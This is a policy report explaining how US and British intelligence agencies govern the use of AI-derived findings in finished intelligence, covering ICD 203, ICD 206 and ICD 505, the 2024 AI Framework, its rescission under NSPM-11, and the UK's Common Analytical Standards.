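# Intelligence community rules for using AI-derived judgments in finished analysis

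## How AI-derived findings enter finished intelligence

Finished intelligence is an assessment that analysts have evaluated, written and reviewed for decision-makers such as presidents, ministers, military commanders and their officials. Raw intelligence is the source material, such as an intercepted call or a satellite photograph, before anyone has examined it thoroughly. Agencies in the United States and Britain now use artificial intelligence (AI) at several stages of turning raw intelligence into finished intelligence. An AI-derived finding is a claim, score, summary or inference that an AI system produced in whole or in part and that an analyst may use. Both governments have issued or commissioned rules, guidance and research on when such a finding may support a judgment. These add to older standards that apply to every assessment, with or without AI.

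### From collection to the reader

In *AI and Expertise*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot attend another government's private deliberations or watch its missile sites, so they leave the observation, and much of the interpretation, to an intelligence service. Readers of an assessment can therefore rarely check it firsthand, and they depend on the people who prepared it and on what those people disclose about how they reached their view.

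The US intelligence community consists of 18 organizations. Their official guide, *How the IC Works*, divides intelligence work into six steps. Policymakers set priorities (planning). Officers recruit sources, intercept communications and take satellite images (collection). Specialists decode and translate messages, process imagery and put human-source reports into a usable form (processing). Analysts weigh the results together, add context and write an assessment (analysis). The assessment then goes to policymakers and military leaders (dissemination). The President's Daily Brief is one such product. Evaluation, the sixth step, continues throughout, and an assessment that raises new questions starts the cycle again.

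The British process is similar but is divided into fewer functions. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, describes four: tasking, collection, all-source assessment and dissemination. All-source analysts draw on every available type of material. The study defines AI-enriched intelligence as insights that come wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI. Wherever such material enters the process, the all-source analysts have to put it in context and explain its limitations to the decision-maker.

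### Where AI comes in, and where its errors go

For years, agencies used AI mostly in the early part of this process. Brown (2024), in *The Incalculable Element*, recalls that they used rudimentary machine learning and computer vision to mine data from technical collection systems and to spot irregularities in overhead surveillance. They use AI mainly because of the volume of data. Hughes and colleagues argue that analysts who work without it may miss important patterns and so fail in their duty to cover the evidence comprehensively. They also cite a Deloitte estimate that AI support could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year. Ellison (2026), in *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, a primer for analysts, expects that installing the tools and training people will substantially reduce any such saving.

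AI-derived findings usually first enter at triage, when software ranks or filters incoming material and people read the top results. An analyst can quickly discard an irrelevant report that the software lets through, but has no sign that it filtered out the one report that contradicted all the others. However careful the analyst is, the finished assessment will then read as if that report had never existed. Hughes and colleagues compare the danger to repeatedly searching one haystack for needles while the rest of the field goes unexamined.

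The output of machine translation and object recognition looks like plain fact. The analyst sees a translated intercept as a page of English, and a recognized vehicle as a label on an image or a number in a count. If the translation has dropped a "not", the error enters the assessment as something a foreign official said. It comes to light if a linguist checks the recording or another source contradicts it. Performance also declines over time. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models degraded in 91 percent of cases as the data they processed diverged from their training data. A recognition system that did well on last year's equipment may do badly when the camouflage changes, and its labels will look the same as before.

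Inference across datasets is harder to check. Ellison distinguishes AI-facilitated outputs, which an analyst could have produced more slowly by hand, from AI-generated outputs, which come from patterns that no analyst working alone could have found. An analyst who doubts a machine's count of trucks can count them, but there is no equivalent test for a link that a model has drawn between two front companies from thousands of weak associations in payment and travel records. Ellison adds that many intelligence questions concern events with little or no precedent, for which there may be too little data to use this kind of technique at all.

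Errors of inference can also grow. Hughes and colleagues describe chains in which one model's output becomes another's input, so that mistakes accumulate or interact in ways nobody foresaw. They also describe a feedback loop. Suppose a biased model marks one district as suspicious. Collectors look harder there and bring back more of the kind of material the model already favors. The model then assigns higher confidence scores to its predictions when it is run on this new material. By the time the finding reaches a draft, it looks stronger than it did at the start, despite no new independent evidence. This error is probably the least likely in this list to show in the final text, because it looks like accumulating support.

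The newest use of AI is drafting. In 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, set out a plan to build generative AI into every analytic platform within two years. The AI would draft judgments and edit text for tradecraft, meaning sound analytic method. Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026) reported both the plan and the agency's first AI-generated intelligence report. *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*, from the trade outlet Techstrong, reported that human officers would still make the final judgments.

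Some errors in AI-drafted text are harder to catch than others. An invented fact with no source is the easiest, since anyone who looks for the source will not find one. A real source attached to a claim it does not support is harder to catch. For example, a draft might cite a report that a minister discussed a withdrawal as evidence that the minister is planning one, and only a person who opens the report will notice. Omissions are harder still, because a missing counterargument gives a reviewer nothing to look up. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, writes that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses in authoritative-sounding prose, and that analysts may give them too much weight. Pfaff also thinks the influence begins before the writing does, when an analyst uses the system to frame the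 problem.

Draft review is the last point at which AI-derived findings can enter finished intelligence. A system that edits for tradecraft might flag an unsupported judgment or a missing alternative. False alarms are only a nuisance, because the analyst sees them, but a flaw the system misses stays in a draft that now seems more reliable for having been checked. An automated edit can also change the substance. Replacing "we cannot rule out" with "it is unlikely that" to tidy a sentence turns an admission of ignorance into an estimate. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, which discusses digital platforms in general, Edmondson warns that platforms that reward speed and legibility wear down deeper understanding, and that such pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error."

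### The standards that already apply

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs), which bind all U.S. intelligence agencies. Two of them govern the content of finished intelligence, and neither mentions AI. Both remain on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, which carries a notice that the community's policies are under review for compliance with executive direction.

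ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine tradecraft standards, four of which apply most directly to AI-derived findings. Every product "shall" be consistent with the standards, but the directive uses "should" for most of the detailed practices, and agencies apply both in a way that suits the product's purpose, sources and deadline.

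Under ICD 203, an analytic product should describe the quality and credibility of its "sources, data, and methodologies," including accuracy, completeness, age, possible deception and the technical elements of collection. A machine-learning system fits most naturally under methodologies, so an assessment that relies heavily on one without describing it already seems inconsistent with the directive. The product should also explain what the analyst does not know and how much the judgment depends on it.

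Under the standard on assumptions, analysts should clearly distinguish the underlying intelligence information, the assumptions they use to frame an argument or bridge a gap, and the judgments they reach from both. If an argument depends on an assumption, the product should state the assumption and explain how the judgment would be affected if it proved wrong. AI inference makes these distinctions harder to maintain. When a model links two companies, the link is already a conclusion, with assumptions built into the model's training data and design. An analyst who cites that link the way one cites an intercept presents a judgment as underlying information.

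Under the standard on alternatives, analysts should identify and assess other plausible explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an improbable event would have grave effects. A language model can help by listing alternatives in seconds, but Pfaff warns that such systems may push analysts toward the most common interpretations. A list of variations on the mainstream view would nominally meet the standard without offering real alternatives. To support its requirements, ICD 203 provides for annual training and a program in each agency that evaluates products against the standards.

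ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) is meant to let readers judge the quality and scope of a product's sources and retrieve them. Analysts must add a numbered endnote for each source on which a judgment, estimate or confidence level depends. They use a source descriptor to explain what affects that source's credibility. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the source base, including which sources corroborate one another and which conflict. The directive defines a source broadly, as any originator or discrete parcel of information that contributes to the analysis or affects it, so an AI output could qualify.

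These sourcing rules would help catch only some of the errors described above. An endnote exposes the invented fact and lets a diligent reviewer find the misread report. It may do little about a bad translation, because ICD 206 advises but does not require analysts to cite the most original source "in a form appropriate for use in analysis," and for an analyst who does not read the language, that form may well be the translation. Endnotes do not reveal triage errors, because they record what the analyst used, and ICD 206 forbids supplementary citations whose only purpose is to show how widely the analyst searched. A reader therefore cannot tell from the notes what a filter excluded.

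### Likelihood, confidence and the model's score

ICD 203 distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that people confuse in ordinary speech. Likelihood is how probable an event or development is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. To express likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, where each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
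|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The likelihood scale excludes 0 and 100 percent, so it has no term for certainty. ODNI discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and any product that mixes them must include a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing. A product must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence," and a likelihood in the same sentence.

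Likelihood and confidence are distinct measures, but much the same factors feed both, which has confused analysts and readers, according to a 2019 paper that ODNI later released (National Intelligence University, 2024). In the paper's example, an analyst could plausibly judge with moderate confidence that one imaginary country, Sylvania, will probably invade another, Freedonia, tomorrow. Judging with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade makes no sense, because poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction contained confidence language that nobody had defined. Congress demanded better in 2004, but the first version of ICD 203, issued in 2007, did not define the levels either. The 2015 version lists what confidence may rest on but still does not define what separates high from moderate or low. According to the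 paper, analysts appear to default to "moderate."

An AI classifier, a system that sorts items into categories, typically attaches a score to each result. Developers often call this a confidence score, but it is neither the likelihood nor the analytic confidence that ICD 203 describes. The score can serve as a probability only if testing shows that it is calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the items scored 0.8, for example, are classified correctly. Even then, that calibration holds only under conditions like those of the test.

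Overall accuracy figures are misleading in a similar way. Suppose a system searches 10,000 satellite images for missile launchers, and 100 of the images contain one. The system correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other images, or 495, so it is about 95 percent accurate overall. But only 90 of the 585 flagged images, about 15 percent, show a launcher. On this evidence alone, the right term on the ODNI scale for the chance that a flagged image shows a launcher is "very unlikely," whereas an analyst who used the 95 percent figure would write "very likely" or "almost certain."

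That calculation is possible because classifiers repeatedly produce the same kind of answer, which testers can compare with known cases. Reviewers can therefore focus on the system itself, including its error rates, the threshold at which it raises a flag, and how closely the test data resemble the current target. Disclosure can also be brief, since a sentence or two on tested performance gives readers most of what they need to know.

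A large language model generates text from patterns in its training data, and one paragraph may contain a dozen claims, some correct and some not. An average benchmark score is little help in judging any one of them. The word "likely" in a draft looks like a term from the ODNI scale, but no one may have estimated a probability. A reviewer has to trace each claim to its evidence, which is why Hughes and colleagues make accurate citation a condition for analysts' use of language models. The reader would need to know which passages the system shaped, what material it used and how far a person verified the result.

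Classifiers and language models increasingly work in sequence, and the classifier's uncertainty can be lost in the handoff. For example, a classifier might mark an object as a launcher with a score of 0.62. A language model summarizing the day's imagery then writes that launchers are present at the site, omitting the score even though no one decided to remove it. An analyst, or another model, then drafts a judgment that the brigade has deployed launchers.

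A rule on AI in finished intelligence needs to specify who must check an AI-derived finding before it supports a judgment, what the writers must tell the reader about the machine's part in the finding, and what evidence besides the system's own output must support it.

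## Which American rules bind analysts after the 2024 memorandum was rescinded

An American analyst who uses an AI-derived finding in December 2026 must still follow ICD 203 and ICD 206, the directives on analysis and sourcing. Most of ICD 505, which ODNI wrote for AI, very probably still applies too. The analyst's agency must also follow NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump signed on June 5, 2026. NSPM-11 withdrew a 2024 policy that had special safeguards for finished intelligence produced by AI alone. ICD 505 took some of its requirements from that policy, and it is uncertain whether those requirements still apply.

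A statute binds the executive branch until Congress changes it, a presidential memorandum binds the agencies until a president withdraws it, and an ICD binds the intelligence agencies until the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) revises it. Guidance is only advice unless a binding document makes it compulsory. Outsiders can rarely enforce any of these in court, so compliance depends mostly on supervisors, internal auditors, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees.

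### The 2020 ethics guidance

ODNI released two documents on AI ethics in July 2020. The DNI had recently approved both, as Trajectory Magazine's *The Principles of AI* reported. The shorter one, *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, commits agencies to six things: respecting the law and human rights; being transparent and accountable; being objective, which includes finding and reducing bias; applying human judgment to what the technology suggests; keeping their systems secure and resilient; and drawing on outside science. The principles "do not modify or supersede applicable laws, executive orders, or policies." They are general norms that agencies should follow when they apply those rules.

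The longer document, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), consists mostly of questions under ten topics: goals and risks, legal obligations, human judgment and accountability, bias and objectivity, testing, version control, documentation, transparency, periodic review, and stewardship. Several bear directly on finished intelligence, including whether a person should step in before the results enter analysis, how outputs will be identified as coming from an AI, how they were independently verified, and how an analyst would respond to a reader who asks, "How do you know this?"

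The framework sets few minimum standards. It does require every system to undergo accuracy testing before deployment, but for most questions an office only has to consider its answer and record it. An office could record that nobody had verified the results and would still have addressed the topic. Ben Huebner, who led ODNI's civil liberties office, told reporters that "the framework isn't a checklist" and called it a tool for a consistent approach, according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020). An analyst who ignored the guidance in 2020 broke no community-wide rule. C4ISRNET also noted that it would be difficult to verify that so many agencies, each with its own mission, were applying the framework.

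### The statute behind the DNI's AI policies

Section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of that year's intelligence authorization act, requires the DNI to set policies for how the agencies acquire, develop and use AI. The stated aim is to accelerate adoption. The DNI must keep those policies consistent with the 2020 principles "or any successor guidance."

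A year later Congress amended the section and gave the DNI until December 22, 2024, to issue more specific policies. The policies had to set minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including conditions for monitoring, auditing, retraining and retiring them. They also had to set documentation standards for purchased systems and for synthetic training data (artificial data that stands in for real records). The DNI must review each policy every year, and the head of every intelligence agency must name a senior official to oversee AI.

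The statute requires the DNI, not analysts, to keep AI policies consistent with the ethics principles, so an analyst who never reads the ethics framework does not violate the statute. The DNI can change the standard by issuing successor guidance. The section sets no penalty for a DNI who violates it, so Congress would have to respond through hearings, budgets or new legislation. A president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum, so whatever NSPM-11 did to other documents, the DNI must still have AI policies for the agencies, and those policies must still fit the ethics principles.

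The code lists no amendment to the section after December 2023. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, a summary updated in April 2026, still includes the duty to follow the ethics guidance. But later intelligence authorization acts could have created separate AI duties without amending this section, so anyone applying these rules needs to check each act as well as the code.

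### The 2024 memorandum and the AI Framework

President Biden's White House (2024) issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024. It directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their policies with several problems in mind, including "threats to analytic integrity when employing AI tools." It also gave ODNI 180 days to issue or update AI guidance for the whole intelligence community.

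The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), known as the AI Framework. It covered AI that forms part of a national security system, which is broadly a government information system that holds classified information or supports intelligence or military operations. AI in all other federal systems fell under M-24-10, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules across the federal government.

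Two provisions of the AI Framework dealt with finished intelligence. The first barred agencies from disseminating analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they warned the reader. The second presumed that using AI as the "sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis" was high-impact, meaning that errors could do serious harm. High-impact uses required minimum practices such as testing, impact assessment and human oversight. An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for up to a year, but had to justify the waiver in writing and report it to the agency head and the national security adviser within three days.

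Both provisions were narrow because they depended on the words "solely" and "sole." If an analyst rewrote one paragraph of a ten-paragraph AI draft, the agency could plausibly argue that neither provision applied. The framework's general definition of high-impact AI might still have covered the case, because it included any AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks to national security. But to apply that test, someone would have had to establish how heavily the eventual decision relied on the AI's part of the assessment.

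The framework required agencies to have ways of holding developers, operators and users accountable, and to protect staff who reported concerns. A footnote ruled out any right to enforce the framework in court, and an agency that ignored it answered to the White House.

### ICD 505

ODNI issued its own directive well before the 180 days ran out. Avril Haines, then the DNI, signed ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The directive cites as its authority the National Security Act of 1947, the 2022 provision that became section 3334m, and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities. It does not list NSM-25 as an authority, but later refers to it as a policy whose goals and direction the directive advances.

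Most of the duties in ICD 505 fall on agencies and their Chief AI Officers. They must approve each AI system for its intended use, test and audit it, enter its model in a central registry, and respond to inaccurate outputs. Analysts must understand the appropriate use of each system they work with, and they remain responsible for analysis that draws on it. They must be able to reject AI-derived findings, and recipients must be told when AI has substantially influenced the data they receive, subject to security exceptions. One clause formally links the AI rules to the older standards, ICD 203 and ICD 206, by requiring agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that analysts can meet those standards.

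ICD 505 also turned the 2020 guidance from advice into an obligation in one area, privacy and civil liberties. Agencies must build safeguards for both into their AI, and those safeguards must at a minimum include adherence to ethics guidance such as the 2020 principles and framework "or successor documents." The obligation is weak because it is hard to prove that an agency has failed to adhere to a list of questions.

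The directive requires each agency to have a procedure for reporting misuse of AI to its Chief AI Officer and to oversight offices, and to accept anonymous complaints where appropriate. ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer reports on AI oversight to the DNI at least once a year. The directive sets no penalty for breaking its rules.

Three kinds of AI fall wholly or largely outside ICD 505:

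- free public tools that an agency uses unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else;
- systems that an agency is only testing before a purchase;
- systems that a parent department provides, provided they serve no intelligence purpose and do not run on intelligence networks.

The directive excludes free tools from every clause except D.5.b, on risk management. If an analyst uses a free chatbot on an unclassified computer to list possible reasons for a foreign minister's resignation, the clauses on notifying recipients and rejecting AI-derived findings do not apply. D.5.b does, and it depends more heavily on the 2024 policy than any other clause.

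### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies, and other agencies with a national security role. It requires them to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source systems, ensure that those systems are reliable and controllable, and keep their leaders accountable.

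Nothing in NSPM-11 deals specifically with finished intelligence. It has no high-impact category or minimum practices like those in the 2024 rules. It forbids agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it requires them to respect civil liberties and privacy law. Its accountability clause makes commanders, directors and agency heads answerable for those obligations, but meeting them would not prevent an agency head from publishing an estimate based on a mistranslated intercept.

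The memorandum's most concrete sanction requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with suppliers that have repeatedly acted inconsistently with the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the four parts into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Some rules on reliability and testing may therefore affect analysts indirectly, through their agency's contract for the system.

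Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." The AI Framework must be part of that guidance, since NSM-25 ordered its creation. It is unclear what else was rescinded, because NSPM-11 does not define "associated guidance" or list the documents it covers.

### What the rescission did to ICD 505

The broadest reading of "associated guidance" covers everything agencies wrote to carry out NSM-25, including ICD 505. This reading has some basis, since NSM-25 ordered ODNI to issue guidance, ODNI issued a directive within the deadline, and the directive refers to NSM-25 repeatedly.

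The case that ICD 505 survived is stronger. The directive rests on statutes and an executive order that NSPM-11 did not change, and Congress had separately required the DNI to issue AI policies by December 2024. NSPM-11 also preserves agency heads' legal authority. Most importantly, section 3(e) requires the heads of intelligence agencies to update their existing policies once new guidance is issued, which would make little sense if section 3(f) had already abolished those policies.

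If ICD 505 remains in force, some of its clauses take their content from the 2024 documents, but others do not depend on them.

| Clause of ICD 505 | Subject | Position after June 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| D.3.d | Privacy and civil liberties safeguards that follow the ethics guidance | Stands alone |
| D.4.b–d | Response to inaccurate outputs, audits, model registry | Stands alone |
| D.5.c, D.5.e | Approval for each use, continued testing | Stands alone |
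| D.6.a–b | Responsibility for analysis, notice to recipients, power to reject findings | Stands alone |
| D.7.c | AI design that lets analysts meet ICD 203 and ICD 206 | Stands alone |
| D.1.b | Statement that the directive advances NSM-25 | Obsolete, but imposed no duty |
| D.3.e, E.2.g | Impact assessments consistent with NSM-25 and the AI Framework | Duty remains, main standard withdrawn |
| D.5.b | Community risk framework with the 2024 use restrictions and minimum practices | Duty remains, required content in doubt |
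| D.5.b(2)–(3) | Waivers and inventories | Depend on what the risk framework now contains |

The impact assessments are the easier of the two problems because clause D.3.e also requires them to be consistent with guidance from ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. To the extent that this guidance exists, agencies still have a standard to follow, although it comes from an office concerned mainly with privacy rather than analytic error.

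Clause D.5.b of ICD 505 is harder to interpret. It requires the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer, an ODNI post, to establish a risk management framework for all the agencies that incorporates, at a minimum, the restrictions and minimum practices "established in the NSM-25 and the AI Framework." One view is that ICD 505 adopted those rules in January 2025, so they remain ODNI policy even though the memorandum has been rescinded. The wording gives this view some support, because the directive names two specific documents without adding "or successor documents," a phrase it uses for the ethics guidance. An agency is also free to adopt the text of a withdrawn document as its own policy.

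The opposing view is that the reference lapsed together with the documents. The DNI answers to the president, who rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It would be odd for a subordinate official to keep enforcing the rescinded rules through a cross-reference. The text somewhat favors the first view. In practice, though, a Chief AI Officer who relied on that view to hold up a system the agency's director wanted would be in a weak position.

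The answer could change if the Chief AI Officer completed the community's risk framework before June 2026. The minimum practices would then already have been in an ODNI document, and they would be rescinded only if that document also counts as "associated guidance." D.5.b also allows the Chief AI Officer to add restrictions and practices to the framework, so ODNI could readopt the 2024 rule on AI-only analysis on its own authority, provided the result was consistent with NSPM-11.

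ODNI has left outdated references in ICD 505 before. It made a technical amendment to the directive to reflect three executive orders of January 20, 2025, one of which revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Yet a clause on Chief AI Officers in the body of ICD 505 still refers to the revoked order. ODNI evidently did not think that this one outdated reference stopped the directive from applying.

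Suppose an agency wants AI to write and send out a daily assessment of a foreign army's movements, with no analyst involved. In May 2026, the agency had to treat this as high-impact AI, carry out the minimum practices or obtain a waiver, and warn readers. If ICD 505 survives, the agency must still approve the system for this purpose, keep testing it, and notify recipients unless a security exception applies. ICD 203 and ICD 206 also apply to the product. The agency may no longer have to show in advance that the expected benefits outweigh the risks, have someone outside the development team evaluate the system, or report a waiver if it skips those steps.

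The rescission means the rules cover an analyst who uses a free chatbot even less. If the 2024 content of D.5.b has lapsed, ICD 505 places little or no specific restriction on that use, and only the general standards for sourcing and argument would help keep the chatbot's errors out of the assessment.

### What has followed since June 2026

NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) and the director of OMB 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. No public copy had been found by early December. That is weak evidence that they missed the deadline, because NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the policy, and the annex due on the same date is classified.

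About a week after NSPM-11, Trump signed a second memorandum that re-established the CNSS, Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. Its members are the secretary of war, the DNI, the director of OMB and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), each acting through a deputy or a chief information officer. The CIA, which produces much of the government's finished intelligence, may only recommend an adviser.

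Agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with the committee's directives and standards. But NSPM-12 is about cybersecurity, and the committee's members come from information technology and security posts. They are well placed to write rules on protecting and testing an AI system, but have less reason to consider whether an analyst can trace a sentence in an AI-drafted assessment back to an intercept.

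NSPM-11 names OMB memorandum M-25-21 as the model for the new policy. OMB issued M-25-21 in April 2025 to replace M-24-10, and it governs AI in federal systems outside national security. It keeps its predecessor's basic design, requiring minimum practices such as testing, impact assessment and human oversight for high-impact uses. NSPM-11 calls for consistency with such rules to the extent appropriate, so a similar design may well return to national security systems. Until it does, those systems have no detailed government-wide policy on AI use comparable to the AI Framework, which no longer applies.

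A new framework that copied M-25-21 faithfully would still leave out finished intelligence. OMB wrote the memorandum for uses such as health care, public benefits and law enforcement, where a bad output harms an identifiable person. The 2024 AI Framework had to add AI-only intelligence analysis to its list. Unless the new framework does the same, a system that writes assessments for the president could fall outside the high-impact category that covers systems screening benefit claims.

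NSPM-11 required the DNI and the secretary of war, acting through the NSA director, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by October 3, 2026. The president's science and technology adviser and the national cyber director were to review the methods, which would be published only after that review and only "where appropriate." No public version had appeared by early December. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, reported on November 23 that the DNI, Jay Clayton, would also serve as acting national cyber director until Kirsten Davies was confirmed. This makes one of the reviewing offices less independent, because if the review is still open, Clayton will be reviewing methods that the DNI's own office helped to submit.

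Clayton, who must decide the future of ICD 505, is also helping to shape AI policy for the whole government as the leader of a White House task force on AI. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which points to early 2027.

No revised ICD 505 has come to light either, and NSPM-11 sets no firm date for one. Agencies must update their policies "following the issuance of the guidance," so a delay in the CNSS policy also delays the revision. Public websites are a poor guide to what is in force. ODNI no longer updates its archived website, so the copy of ICD 505 there would stay the same even if a new version existed. In July 2026, a month after the rescission, ODNI's *AI Ethics* page still listed the 2024 AI Framework, along with interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models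 (large general-purpose AI models). ODNI may still have considered the AI Framework useful, or nobody may have updated the page.

When the DNI revises ICD 505, section 3334m will require the new version to fit the 2020 principles or a successor to them. Those principles include transparency toward intelligence customers and the application of human judgment, but they are so general that many rules would satisfy them. The DNI could probably weaken the clauses on notice to recipients and the rejection of AI-derived findings without violating the statute, though removing them would be harder to defend.

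### The dispute over the rescission

The administration argues that the old rules slowed the agencies down. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for dependence on single vendors. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates." The argument about speed is reasonable. AI developers release new models every few months. If an agency needs half a year to assess and approve one, its analysts will always work with weaker tools than the public can buy, and NSPM-11 explicitly aims to close that gap. Slow approval can also harm analysis, since an analyst without a good translation tool may leave relevant material unread.

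Neither document gives an example of a system that the 2024 rules delayed, or any figure for the delay. The AI Framework allowed waivers when a practice would unacceptably impede critical operations, and the DNI was to publish the number of waivers each year. A high count would have supported the administration's case. The burden on finished intelligence was probably light, because the framework's list of high-impact uses covered analysis only when AI was the sole means of producing it. An analyst who used AI to search, translate or summarize would not normally have triggered the minimum practices on that ground.

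In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that the government removed concrete protections and put nothing equivalent in their place. It says NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights while telling agencies little about how to protect them. It also objects that parts of the memorandum refer to the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, although the law protects noncitizens in the United States too. The text supports EPIC's main point, since NSPM-11 has no counterpart to the 2024 list of high-impact uses or the minimum practices. But EPIC focuses on people's rights and does not discuss ICD 203, ICD 206 or ICD 505, which lessen the effect of this loss on finished intelligence.

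Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, each assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and take a milder view. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards. The government depends on AI that private companies build, so it demands that their systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and plans to test them itself. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The memorandum also leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress may set the limits on government use of AI. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements of the policy into law.

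Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in the policy, because both presidents made human officials responsible for what AI does. Horowitz has doubts about implementation, because this accountability works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and Horowitz questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so.

The claim of continuity is more accurate for the chain of command than for the production of assessments. The four qualities Nguyen describes apply to AI systems, not to the judgments analysts draw from them. NSPM-11 defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The launcher detector described earlier could meet such a requirement even though most of the images it flags contain no launcher. The 2024 framework at least treated AI-only analysis as a separate risk. NSPM-11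 does not mention that risk and leaves it to the intelligence directives, but it has also ordered the agencies to bring their policies into line with its own text.

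## British standards and the 2024 study of AI and uncertainty

There is no known British counterpart to ICD 505 for the analysts who write assessments for ministers. They follow professional standards that apply to every assessment and do not mention AI. The government commissioned a study of how AI fits those standards, the 2024 report by Hughes and colleagues, but it is research and is not binding.

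### The standards after Iraq

Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction found that several key judgments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. As Hughes and colleagues summarize the review, Butler wanted assessments to draw on a wide range of information, make clear how reliable the sources were, and separate confirmed facts from interpretation and speculation. He also wanted a culture that encouraged challenge. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq War, which reported in 2016, focused more on the readers of intelligence. It concluded that ministers and officials should make major decisions collectively, after proper debate, and should understand how strong the evidence is.

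The government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in 2005 in response to the Butler review. The PHIA and their team set standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which they are part of. The JIO writes all-source assessments for the prime minister, the National Security Council and senior officials, and the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) reviews and endorses them. The JIO had only 116 staff in March 2024 and had produced 47 JIC assessments, 22 intelligence briefs and 166 papers called Spotlights in the previous year, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025).

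PHIA (2025) lists eight Common Analytical Standards. According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, they apply to everyone in the profession who does all-source assessment, and each assessment body can add its own detail. They are professional standards rather than law. Most of the text uses "should," and it sets no penalty. The table pairs each standard with a way AI could make it harder to meet, drawn from Hughes and colleagues.

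| Standard | What it asks for | How AI could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Freedom from political or other outside influence | Analysts who think a system infallible stop challenging it |
| Clear | Coherent judgments, with assumptions and uncertainty stated | Analysts cannot fully see an opaque model's limits |
| Comprehensive | Use of all available and relevant sources | Automated triage narrows the search to familiar material |
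| Auditable | Full references and a record of methods | One output may blend sources of differing reliability |
| Relevant | An answer to the customer's question | A badly framed query brings back a beside-the-point answer |
| Rigorous | Suitable methods and competing hypotheses | A system tuned to known patterns misses new ones |
| Objective | Awareness of bias, and judgments that evidence could disprove | A biased model steers collection toward similarly biased data |
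| Timely | Delivery while the product is still useful | Checking outputs by hand uses up the time saved |

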